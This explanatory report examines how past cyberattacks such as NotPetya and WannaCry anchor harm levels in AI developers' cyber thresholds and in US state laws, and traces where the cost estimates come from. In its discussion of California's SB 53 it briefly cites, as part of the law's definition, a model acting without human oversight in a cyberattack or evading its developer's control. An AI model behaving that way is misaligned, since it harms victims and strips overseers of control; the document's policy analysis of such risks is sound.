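# How past cyberattacks are used to define catastrophic harm in AI cyber thresholds

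## What it means to measure an AI threshold against a past attack

An AI cyber threshold is the level of hacking ability at which a developer or lawmaker considers a model dangerous enough to warrant action, such as more testing, stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Setting that level requires some idea of how much harm would be catastrophic, and people often base that idea on past cyberattacks. A past event used to define how much harm counts as severe or catastrophic is a severity anchor.

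Five past attacks matter most here. WannaCry and NotPetya were malicious software that spread through computer networks around the world in 2017. In 2021, criminals attacked the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel in the United States. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and again in December 2016.

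### The attacks and the words for them

Many attacks start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that leaves a system open to attack. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to take control of a system, typically without the owner noticing. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it take different skills.

A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each machine. Many early worms travelled by email and needed somebody to open an attachment, but others need no action from the victim. The payload is what the software does once it gets inside. Ransomware encrypts data, and the attacker then demands payment to restore it. A wiper destroys data with no way to recover it. Because "worm" describes how software spreads and the other two terms describe its payload, one program can be both a worm and a wiper.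 NotPetya was both, although it displayed a ransom demand. WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware.

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers and centrifuges, as opposed to the office computers that hold email and invoices. Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine reached operational technology. The Colonial Pipeline attackers got into the office computers, and the company itself stopped the fuel.

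| Attack | Date | Attributed attacker | Target | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | May 2017 | North Korea | Windows computers worldwide | Encrypted files until a kill switch halted the spread |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | Russia | Organisations in Ukraine | Wiped data there and at companies far beyond |
| Colonial Pipeline | May 2021 | DarkSide, a criminal ransomware group | Office computers of a US fuel pipeline operator | Operator shut its pipeline for several days |
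| Stuxnet | Discovered in 2010 | United States and Israel, by wide report; neither has admitted it | Control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | Damaged centrifuges |
| Ukraine's power grid | December 2015 and December 2016 | Russia | Regional electricity distributors, then a transmission station near Kyiv | Power cuts that ended within hours |

Governments were behind most of these attacks. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, an essay on whether the balance between attackers and defenders holds under AI, attributes both 2017 outbreaks to reckless government activity within a six-week period. According to Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it did severe harm around the world.

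### Frontier AI frameworks and three ways to write a threshold

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for in its models and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had followed by mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) The frameworks cover only the most severe risks and leave ordinary misuse to usage policies. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must add safeguards before releasing the model or training it further. The Forum argues for this if-then form on the grounds that these risks mostly haven't appeared yet, and a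 trigger fixed in advance keeps a company from building protections years too early or noticing the need too late.

Developers can write the "if" in several ways. One is a capability threshold, which describes something the model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. In a 2026 report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds had become the most common type in this field.

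An outcome threshold describes a harmful event, and the developer assesses how much its model would help someone cause it. One outcome in Meta's framework is the automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice. Taking over a well-protected network could also count as a capability, so the line between outcome and capability thresholds is blurry. Another of Meta's cyber outcomes, widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, is more clearly a harm.

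A risk threshold is a limit on the combined likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a cyber example in which a model may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do economic damage of size X, with X and Y left unspecified. Other industries have set numerical limits of this kind for decades. Under US aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

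Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds concern harm to society directly, while a capability is only a proxy for it. But nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably, so they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company should first decide how much risk is too much, then build a risk model that describes the paths from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. It can use the risk model to identify the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and test for that ability. Expert judgement and the benefits of the AI model should also inform the capability threshold.

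### The harm level behind each threshold

Each of these thresholds needs a harm level, which is the amount of harm that a framework or law treats as catastrophic, stated as a sum of money, a number of deaths or a description of effects.

A risk threshold states the harm level explicitly as X. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company sets X at $10 billion and Y at one percentage point a year. For attacks of exactly that size, it is accepting up to $100 million a year in extra expected losses (0.01 × $10 billion). Suppose it chose $10 billion because a famous attack had cost about that much, but better accounting later halves the estimate. If the company lowers X to match, attacks that cost between $5 billion and $10 billion also count towards the one percentage point, so a model that passed last year could fail this year without having changed.

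An outcome threshold only partly specifies its level of harm. For example, someone applying Meta's fraud threshold must first decide what counts as "widespread economic damage."

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, so the level of harm behind it is easy to miss. Automating a cyberattack isn't catastrophic in itself, and companies regularly pay security testers to attack their systems. Frameworks include the ability because someone has judged that the attacks it makes possible would do enough damage. If that judgement is unstated, test scores are hard to interpret. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, point out that it is currently difficult to say whether a weak score means a model is safe or a strong score means it is too risky. They also separate how much harm to expect, which a risk model can estimate, from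 how much harm is acceptable, which they leave to others. There is little consensus on the acceptable level, with stated harm levels running from $1 billion in a Californian law to more than $100 billion in OpenAI's framework.

The same gap appears when a developer argues that its model is harmless. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable; the nuclear, rail and aviation industries use them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a possible safety case for hacking. It uses an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that the model could not do the dangerous thing even with every safeguard removed.

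The argument starts with the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it down into risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technically minded person without cybersecurity expertise might use the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks tasks that stand in for a real attack, usually "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. If the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on those tasks, the developer concludes that this risk model is no cause for concern. The developer should also show that the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do.

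The whole argument depends on what "unacceptable" means in its top claim, and Goemans and colleagues do not define it. They treat the acceptable level of risk as settled elsewhere, because setting it is a value judgement that must also weigh AI's benefits. The template tells developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least skill to cause harm, on the reasoning that an AI model that fails at these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. But which risk models are easiest depends on what counts as harm. If a modest online fraud counts, the easiest route takes very little skill, and a capable chatbot may already have enough. If only something on the scale of NotPetya counts, most of the easy routes are excluded and the developer has a much simpler case to make.

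Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached "Critical", the level above High. On 5 November, CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that the company had given that rating to a specialised hacking model and released it to a small group of vetted customers. Once a developer can no longer argue inability, it has to argue from its safeguards, and it still needs a harm level to judge how strong those safeguards must be. The wording of OpenAI's thresholds may soon be replaced, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the whole framework.

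### Three jobs for a past attack

People in these debates may cite a past attack to prove that a kind of harm is possible, to give the size of that harm, or to supply a scenario to test against. These uses require different evidence, and an attack that suits one may be useless for another.

Proving that an attack is possible requires the least historical evidence. One well-documented case is enough, without cost estimates. This helps because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, developers have limited evidence about how extreme harm would come about. But an attack that has never happened may still be possible, so Goemans and colleagues treat conventional and new kinds of attack differently. For conventional attacks, past experience lets a developer list the main risk models and test them. For new kinds, they rely on watching for problems after release, with a plan to take the system offline.

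The size of the harm from a past attack is harder to determine, because someone has to estimate it and decide which kinds of harm to count. Halstead and Righetti count economic losses to firms and consumers, such as lost revenue and repair costs, and leave out effects on health and on relations between states. Luck also affects how much harm an attack does. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped the attack after seven hours, so its actual cost is a poor guide to the damage a similar worm would do without one. Some analysts therefore measure against a worst-case version of the attack, with a realistic change that would have made it more harmful.

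A company that uses a past attack as a scenario needs to know how the attack worked. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies look for worst cases in precedents such as NotPetya or the Morris Worm of 1988, and then describe the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and the resulting damage. The company can then look for the stage that stops most would-be attackers and check whether its model helps with it. Halstead and Righetti do this for worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. They conclude that the hard step is an "elite exploit", which needs no action by the victim, gives a high degree of control and works on more than 10 million systems.

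None of the three uses of a past attack covers likelihood, so the Y in a risk threshold can't be taken from an attack such as NotPetya. A past attack shows what happened once, in the conditions of its year, and in these five cases without help from a modern AI model. We need other evidence to estimate how many people would try something similar, and how many more would succeed with an AI system's help (the extra ability is known as uplift).

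Stuxnet is strong evidence of what is possible, because it established that software can wreck industrial machinery. Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview with a security researcher at ETH Zurich, discusses why it is still the go-to example of a sophisticated attack that worked. But Stuxnet is a poor measure of the size of harm. Halstead and Righetti judge its economic damage relatively limited, although its geopolitical effects may have been important. If a lawmaker set the harm threshold at the cost of repairing Stuxnet's damage, it would probably include many ordinary ransomware cases. Stuxnet is also hard to use as a test scenario, because attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader range of skills than a worm does, and no single exercise covers them all.

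## The harm levels written into company frameworks and laws

Three US states have written the same harm level for AI into law: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Most AI companies describe catastrophic harm in words, but OpenAI gives figures, and its dollar figure is at least 100 times the states'. None of these definitions mentions a past cyberattack or includes a calculation, so the wording alone doesn't show why those levels were chosen.

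### California's definition

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first US law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they set thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk." They can choose their own capability thresholds, but the law defines "catastrophic risk."

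The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to harm at the level above. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
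- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in carrying out a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would reach the level. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, omits serious injuries, giving the level as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage." It also doesn't limit the damage to property, whereas the law counts only "damage to, or loss of, property."

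Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data or stolen trade secrets could plausibly count. A fall in a company's share price does not. It is less clear whether lost income counts. Suppose an attack on a manufacturer destroys $600 million of equipment and data and shuts down its factories, costing it another $900 million in sales. An economist would put the damage at $1.5 billion, but the attack reaches California's level only if lost sales are a loss of property. An earlier draft covered "damage to rights in money or property," according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law drops the reference to money. Estimates of what a cyberattack cost often include lost revenue, as Halstead and Righetti's do, so they aren't directly comparable with the $1 billion in the law.

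The single-incident requirement also excludes some expensive harm. If a criminal group used an AI agent to attack 400 companies over a year and each lost $5 million of data, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the level. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct," under which the year's attacks might have counted together. A worm fits the final wording better, because its makers release it once and the damage spreads. But the law doesn't define "incident," so a court could still disagree.

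The condition on human oversight excludes even more. If criminals use a model to write ransomware but pick the victims, break in and demand payment themselves, people are directing the attack, so the harm appears to fall outside the definition, however large it is. People also planned and directed NotPetya, WannaCry and the Colonial Pipeline attack, so a repeat in which AI played a supporting role would probably not qualify either. California does not apply the oversight condition to weapons, and its definition covers a model that gives a person expert-level help with a biological weapon.

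The law doesn't state how much direction counts as "meaningful," so it is unclear whether giving a model the name of a target and leaving it to do everything else would qualify. As models need less guidance, more cases will be unclear.

Companies set different cyber thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies two core thresholds among the Forum's members. One is for a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is for a model that carries out whole attacks without human intervention. California's definition covers only autonomous attacks, so a company that tested only for those could miss a model's ability to help non-experts, which most of its peers consider a main danger.

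The definition also excludes harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. The second exclusion probably covers a model that only repeats published exploit code.

The definition also affects what companies must report. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident," which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A single bodily injury also counts if it results from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or from loss of control of the model. But if a model carried out a cyberattack on its own that destroyed $900 million of property and hurt nobody, the damage alone would not require a report.

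### Where the states' figures came from

New York passed the RAISE Act and then amended it to follow California's law. The original version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damages, according to Cooley's law firm briefing *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces that term with "catastrophic risk" and uses California's figures, single-incident rule, condition on human oversight and exclusion of lost share value.

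Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition as virtually identical to California's and New York's. A late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's wording almost exactly. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois adopted a definition that already existed, so the three laws should not be counted as three separate judgements that $1 billion is the right level.

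An earlier draft of California's bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law lowered that threshold to more than 50 but kept the damage figure at $1 billion. Together, the two figures imply that one casualty was equivalent to $10 million of damage in the draft ($1 billion ÷ 100) and $20 million in the final law. If both figures came from one estimate of how bad a catastrophe is, we would expect them to change together. It seems more likely that lawmakers chose round numbers and then negotiated.

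The negotiation mostly narrowed the bill. The committee's September analysis lists changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns, such as raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluding lost share value. Halving the casualty figure, however, broadened the bill to cover more events.

SB 53's opening findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as ways advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but they give no example of a past attack and don't explain the $1 billion figure. They credit the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm. SB 53 is much narrower and relies on transparency, so a company can still sell a model that poses a catastrophic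 risk as long as it has published its framework and follows it.

The law does not tie these figures to any past attack, so a lower estimate of what NotPetya cost would not change them. That stability is useful to companies, which need to know what the law requires. But if people think $1 billion is too high or too low, the law gives no reasoning for them to dispute.

California also has no regular process for revisiting the figure. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but not "catastrophic risk." The harm level will also fall in real terms as prices rise, because the law doesn't adjust it for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years' time will be worth about $740 million in today's money. In New York, the office that runs the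 scheme can recommend changes to any part of the law in its annual reports, starting in 2028.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At the lowest reading, that is 2,000 people or $200 billion, about 40 times California's casualty figure and 200 times its damage figure. An attack that cost $10 billion would be ten times California's damage figure but only a twentieth of OpenAI's.

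"Economic damage" is also a broader term than damage to property and more naturally includes lost sales, so the manufacturer's $900 million in lost sales would presumably count towards OpenAI's total.

A company has good reasons to set a higher level than a lawmaker does. Reaching California's level leads to disclosure, which is a fairly small burden on a developer. Reaching a threshold in OpenAI's framework can delay a product or require expensive safeguards, so the company has reason to reserve its thresholds for the worst cases. The drawback is that an attack costing tens of billions of dollars, which most people would call a disaster, falls below the framework's level for severe harm.

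California's harm level still applies to OpenAI. SB 53 requires large developers' frontier AI frameworks to address catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so a framework that considers only harms in the hundreds of billions of dollars would not comply.

It is also hard to see how OpenAI gets from its harm level to its capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum quotes the "Critical" threshold as it stood in January 2026. A model meets it if it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.) A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither criterion includes a sum of money or a number of deaths. OpenAI presumably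 believes that a model with these abilities could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a reader can't tell whether a lower harm level, such as $1 billion, would have led it to set the capability threshold lower.

### Companies that describe harm in words

The Forum's report collects the cyber thresholds of six member companies as they stood in January 2026. None contains a figure for money or deaths.

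Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to measuring harm. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale." Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage adds $1 billion in expected harm, and so does a model that adds ten points to the chance of a $10 billion attack. The Forum classes this as a capability threshold, but its wording is close to that of a risk threshold without numbers. Because "severe" has no figure attached, two people at the company could agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether a model had reached the level.

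Microsoft's framework has four levels. At "High," a model meaningfully helps attackers of low to medium skill carry out "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The description of the top level, "Critical," doesn't mention harm. A model reaches it by helping a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or by enabling an expert with plenty of resources to attack well-protected targets in new ways. Microsoft may assume that these abilities would lead to worse harm than at "High," but it doesn't say so.

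Anthropic's wording concerned the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks," for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits. Its only reference to harm is the word "destructive," which applies whether an attack wipes the computers of one company or of thousands.

A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it helps someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking to find new "high-value" vulnerabilities and automate exploiting them. "High-value" describes the vulnerabilities, and the threshold doesn't set a level of damage that exploiting them must be able to cause.

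Companies have a reason to write thresholds in terms of abilities, which are easier to measure than future harm. A tester can check whether a model finds a certain kind of flaw, but can't check whether it would cause $50 billion of damage. However, the Forum notes that vague terms such as "significant," "meaningful" and "material" leave room for developers to use their own judgement, which makes it hard to compare companies.

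The thresholds also focus on less capable attackers than the governments behind famous attacks such as WannaCry and NotPetya. Almost all of them concern help to people, mainly those with little skill. The Forum points out that frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-funded groups might use a model, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. Of the six companies' thresholds, only Microsoft's "Critical" level explicitly mentions an expert with plenty of resources. A company that sizes catastrophic harm by a government's attack but tests only whether its model helps novices is in effect asking whether a novice with the model could do what previously took a state. That is a reasonable question, but the past attack gives no evidence about the answer, because no novice carried it out.

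The Forum leaves open how to count harm across many attackers. A model might help thousands of novices a little each, until defenders can't keep up, or help one group carry out a single enormous attack. California's single-incident rule effectively covers only the second kind of harm, while most company thresholds don't specify either kind.

### Meta's revised outcomes

Meta has since replaced the cyber outcomes in the Forum's list. In its original framework, the first outcome was the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, whatever damage followed. Only the third outcome, on fraud and scams, named a harm, "widespread economic damage." The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, ties all three to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss":

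- Cyber 1 is a model that substantially lowers the barrier to, or the cost of, an attack with those consequences.
- Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-day flaws in popular software, with those consequences.
- Cyber 3 is the same scale of harm through fraud, extortion and scams.

This makes harm central to all three outcomes, but Meta gives no figures. A loss of $50 million would be significant for most companies but trivial for a national economy. The missing figure also affects how Meta tests its models. Meta can rate a model as high risk if the model exploits a "critical" vulnerability in popular software, meaning one whose exploitation could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss. Testers therefore have to decide for themselves how much harm counts.

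Meta explains what makes an outcome catastrophic, which few of the other documents do. The outcome must meet four conditions. Meta must be able to simulate a plausible path to it. Its effects must be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. It must be "net new," meaning that nobody could bring it about in that form using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Its effects must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

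Under Meta's "net new" condition, a past attack is a baseline for what attackers could already do, rather than a severity anchor, and the company looks for harm beyond it. NotPetya shows that a government agency can release a destructive worm without any help from AI, so that outcome isn't new. Meta's examples of what could make an outcome new are its scale, the type of attacker and the cost. A NotPetya-sized attack could therefore qualify if a small criminal group carried it out, or if it cost a tiny fraction of the usual amount.

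Cyber 3 does not fit the fourth condition well. Scam losses usually build up over months across many victims, and some of the money can be recovered or repaid. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and it handles those outside the framework, yet the framework includes mass fraud. California's SB 53 would exclude most of the fraud that could be catastrophic under Meta's policy, because thousands of separate scams are hard to describe as a single incident.

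### Which documents name a past attack

Among these documents, only the Frontier Model Forum's report refers to particular attacks. It suggests that companies study "historical precedents of catastrophic cyberattacks like NotPetya or the Morris Worm," consult or survey experts, and hold workshops with AI researchers and security specialists.

The Forum calls both attacks catastrophic but gives no cost for either. The cost of the Morris worm is a particularly poor guide to the damage a similar worm would do now, because in 1988 the internet linked only a tiny fraction of the computers it does today. The worm is more useful as proof that one program can spread across a network faster than people can respond. The Forum seems to offer the Morris worm and NotPetya as sources of scenarios, and its advice does not turn either into a harm level. The report does not state that any member company derived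 a threshold from them.

Company thresholds don't name past attacks, but past attacks may still have influenced them. Companies don't publish all of their reasoning. Meta, for instance, withholds the full steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency against security. Someone at a company may well have had NotPetya in mind when choosing the word "severe" or a figure in the billions. But outsiders can't check a connection that nobody has written down, so it would be wrong to say that NotPetya set the level in any of these documents.

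The table below covers the laws, the company frameworks and the Forum's advice. The entries for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft give their wording as of January 2026.

| Document | Harm level | Measure used | Past attack named |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | People; property damage | None |
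| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | People; property damage | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Virtually identical to California | People; property damage | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | People; economic damage | None in its definition or cyber thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | "Severe scale" | Expected harm, without a figure | None |
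| Microsoft's cyber thresholds | "Highly disruptive or destructive" attacks, at the "High" level | Description of effects | None |
| Anthropic's cyber threshold | "Destructive" attacks | Description of effects | None |
| Amazon's cyber threshold | Not stated | Attacker's skill and the flaws found | None |
| Meta's framework, second version | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | People; money, without figures | None in its cyber outcomes |
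| Frontier Model Forum's report | Not stated | Worst-case scenarios | NotPetya and the Morris worm |

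## NotPetya and WannaCry: where the billion-dollar estimates come from

The damage from NotPetya is usually put at $10 billion, and the damage from WannaCry at $4 billion or $8 billion. No public calculation has been found for any of these figures. Later attempts to calculate the damage gave $2.6 billion to $17 billion for NotPetya and roughly $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry, depending largely on whose losses were included.

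### What the worms did and whom they hit

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. In less than a week it infected 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017). It spread using EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked a month earlier. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Victims included FedEx and England's National Health Service (NHS).

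WannaCry encrypted files and demanded $300 in bitcoin for each computer, but few victims paid. *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (CBS News, 2017) gave an early count of under $100,000 in total ransom. Any cost in the billions therefore has to come from lost working time and repairs, which thousands of organisations paid for separately.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. US Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) explain in *Pirates without Borders* that hackers from Russian military intelligence had planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. The worm infected most companies operating in Ukraine, then spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinationals to company networks around the world. Like WannaCry, it used EternalBlue, but it could also steal passwords from infected machines,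 so it reached computers that already had Microsoft's fix.

After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days, and the drugmaker Merck couldn't fill orders for some vaccines. Ukraine had by far the most infections. According to a Ukrainian official whom Halstead and Righetti cite, about a tenth of the country's computers failed on the day of the attack, and about half of those were beyond repair.

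### The first figures

In February 2018 the US government formally blamed Russia for NotPetya. White House press secretary Sarah Sanders called it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history" (Fortune, 2018). The $10 billion figure became public later that year in a Wired article by Andy Greenberg. Halstead and Righetti trace it to Tom Bossert, the Trump administration's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack.

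Bossert may well have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. But without a calculation, nobody can tell whether he included lost sales, losses further down the supply chain or the damage inside Ukraine. The administration was also threatening to retaliate against Russia, which gave it a reason to stress how bad the attack had been.

The claim that NotPetya was the costliest attack ever has since spread into academic work. Crosignani and her co-authors call it the most damaging cyberattack in history, citing Greenberg's reporting and a news article about the White House statement. Their own dollar estimate is separate evidence about the size of the damage, but their ranking is not independent of those sources.

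Two of the estimates for WannaCry come from Cyence, which modelled cyber risk for insurers. Within days of the outbreak, it estimated the potential cost at $4 billion, while other groups expected hundreds of millions, according to CBS News. By 23 May, Cyence's figure was $8 billion, according to *Re/insurance to take minimal share of $8 billion WannaCry economic loss* (Gallin, 2017). Halstead and Righetti looked for the calculation behind either number and found none. The chief executive of KnowBe4, a security company that helps firms avoid phishing, estimated the cost of the first four days at more than $1 billion, based on downtime at large organisations.

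These early figures persist in later studies. A Columbia SIPA case study (2022) puts WannaCry's losses at about $4 billion. *Building Resilience in Cybersecurity* (Awiszus, Bell and colleagues, 2023) gives a range from hundreds of millions to $4 billion, the same range CBS News reported while companies were still cleaning up. A number that appears in several reputable sources can look well supported even if they all took it from the same press coverage.

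Three weeks after NotPetya, in July 2017, Cyence also estimated that the attack had cost $850 million and WannaCry $8 billion, according to Reuters' *Global cyber attack could spur $53 billion in losses* (2017). Most people now consider NotPetya the more costly attack. Merck alone went on to report $670 million in costs from NotPetya, and eight companies together reported more than twice Cyence's estimate. Cyence published that estimate before Maersk and Merck had disclosed their losses, so it had little data to work from. It produced its WannaCry figures even sooner after that attack, and there's no reason to think they were more accurate.

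### Eight companies and $1.8 billion

Halstead and Righetti found only one estimate of NotPetya's damage that had a published method, which Crosignani and colleagues produced. To identify companies that the worm had hit directly, Crosignani's team first searched US company filings from 2017 and 2018 for words such as "NotPetya," read more than 4,500 newspaper articles, and checked the result against Greenberg's book on the attack. Eight companies remained after they excluded firms in Ukraine and Russia, as well as organisations such as government agencies and hospitals that don't publish accounts the way listed companies do.

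| Company | Reported cost | What the company described |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing costs and repairs |
| FedEx | $400 million | Lost revenue at its European delivery business, and restoring systems |
| Maersk | $300 million | Lost revenue, restoring systems and other one-off costs |
| Mondelez | $180 million | $84 million to investigate and restore networks; the rest lost sales |
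| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Halted production, shipping and invoicing |
| Nuance | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue and $24 million to restore systems |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | €35 million of sales delayed by a quarter, with other costs still to be added up |
| WPP | $15 million | Cost before insurance |

The reported losses total just over $1.8 billion, and Merck, FedEx and Maersk account for three-quarters of that. These are the most solid numbers in the debate, because listed companies must answer to investors for them. But they mix different kinds of loss. A company that loses $100 of sales usually loses less than $100, because it saves some of the cost of making and delivering the goods. Beiersdorf's figure looks like little more than its delayed sales converted into dollars, and the company made those sales a few months later.

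The mix of lost sales and restoration costs also matters under California's law, which may not count lost sales. The list gives separate figures for investigating and restoring systems only for Mondelez and Nuance. Those costs came to $108 million of the two companies' $272 million in losses, or 40%. If the same share held for all eight companies, restoration would have cost about $720 million, which is below California's $1 billion level even if a court accepted all of it as property damage. Other victims, above all in Ukraine, could push the total past $1 billion, but it would be close. NotPetya is routinely estimated to have cost $10 billion, but it may have done only about a tenth of that in damage of the kind the law counts.

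### From $1.8 billion to $9.1 billion

Most of the estimated NotPetya total comes from losses at companies the malware never infected. If Maersk can't move containers, its customers may run out of parts or miss their own deliveries. Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure these indirect losses using a database of business relationships, which listed 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight infected companies.

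Profits rise and fall for many reasons, so they compared each customer with similar companies that had no link to the eight. They use the example of two US makers of medical equipment that are about the same size. Company A ships with Maersk, and company B ships with Evergreen, which escaped the worm. If both had a bad year because hospitals bought less equipment, B's results would show that too. What remains after subtracting B's change from A's is the estimated effect of the attack:

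effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. The outcome is yearly profit before interest and taxes, as a share of the company's total assets. For example, if A's share fell from 7% to 5% and B's fell from 7% to 6.5%, the estimated effect would be a drop of 1.5 percentage points. The study compared each customer with companies in the same country, industry and size band, using data from 2014 to 2018.

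There are good reasons to trust the comparison. A company's choice of shipping firm has little to do with whether that firm ran M.E.Doc in Ukraine, so the customers' own choices did not cause the shock. Their profits had also moved in step with those of the comparison companies before 2017. As expected, profits fell by 2.9 points among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry, while those with five or more saw no clear fall. Neither the eight companies' own suppliers nor the customers' customers had measurable losses.

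Customers' profits as a share of assets fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points, a large drop given that the typical company in the sample earned about 5%. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.5 points.

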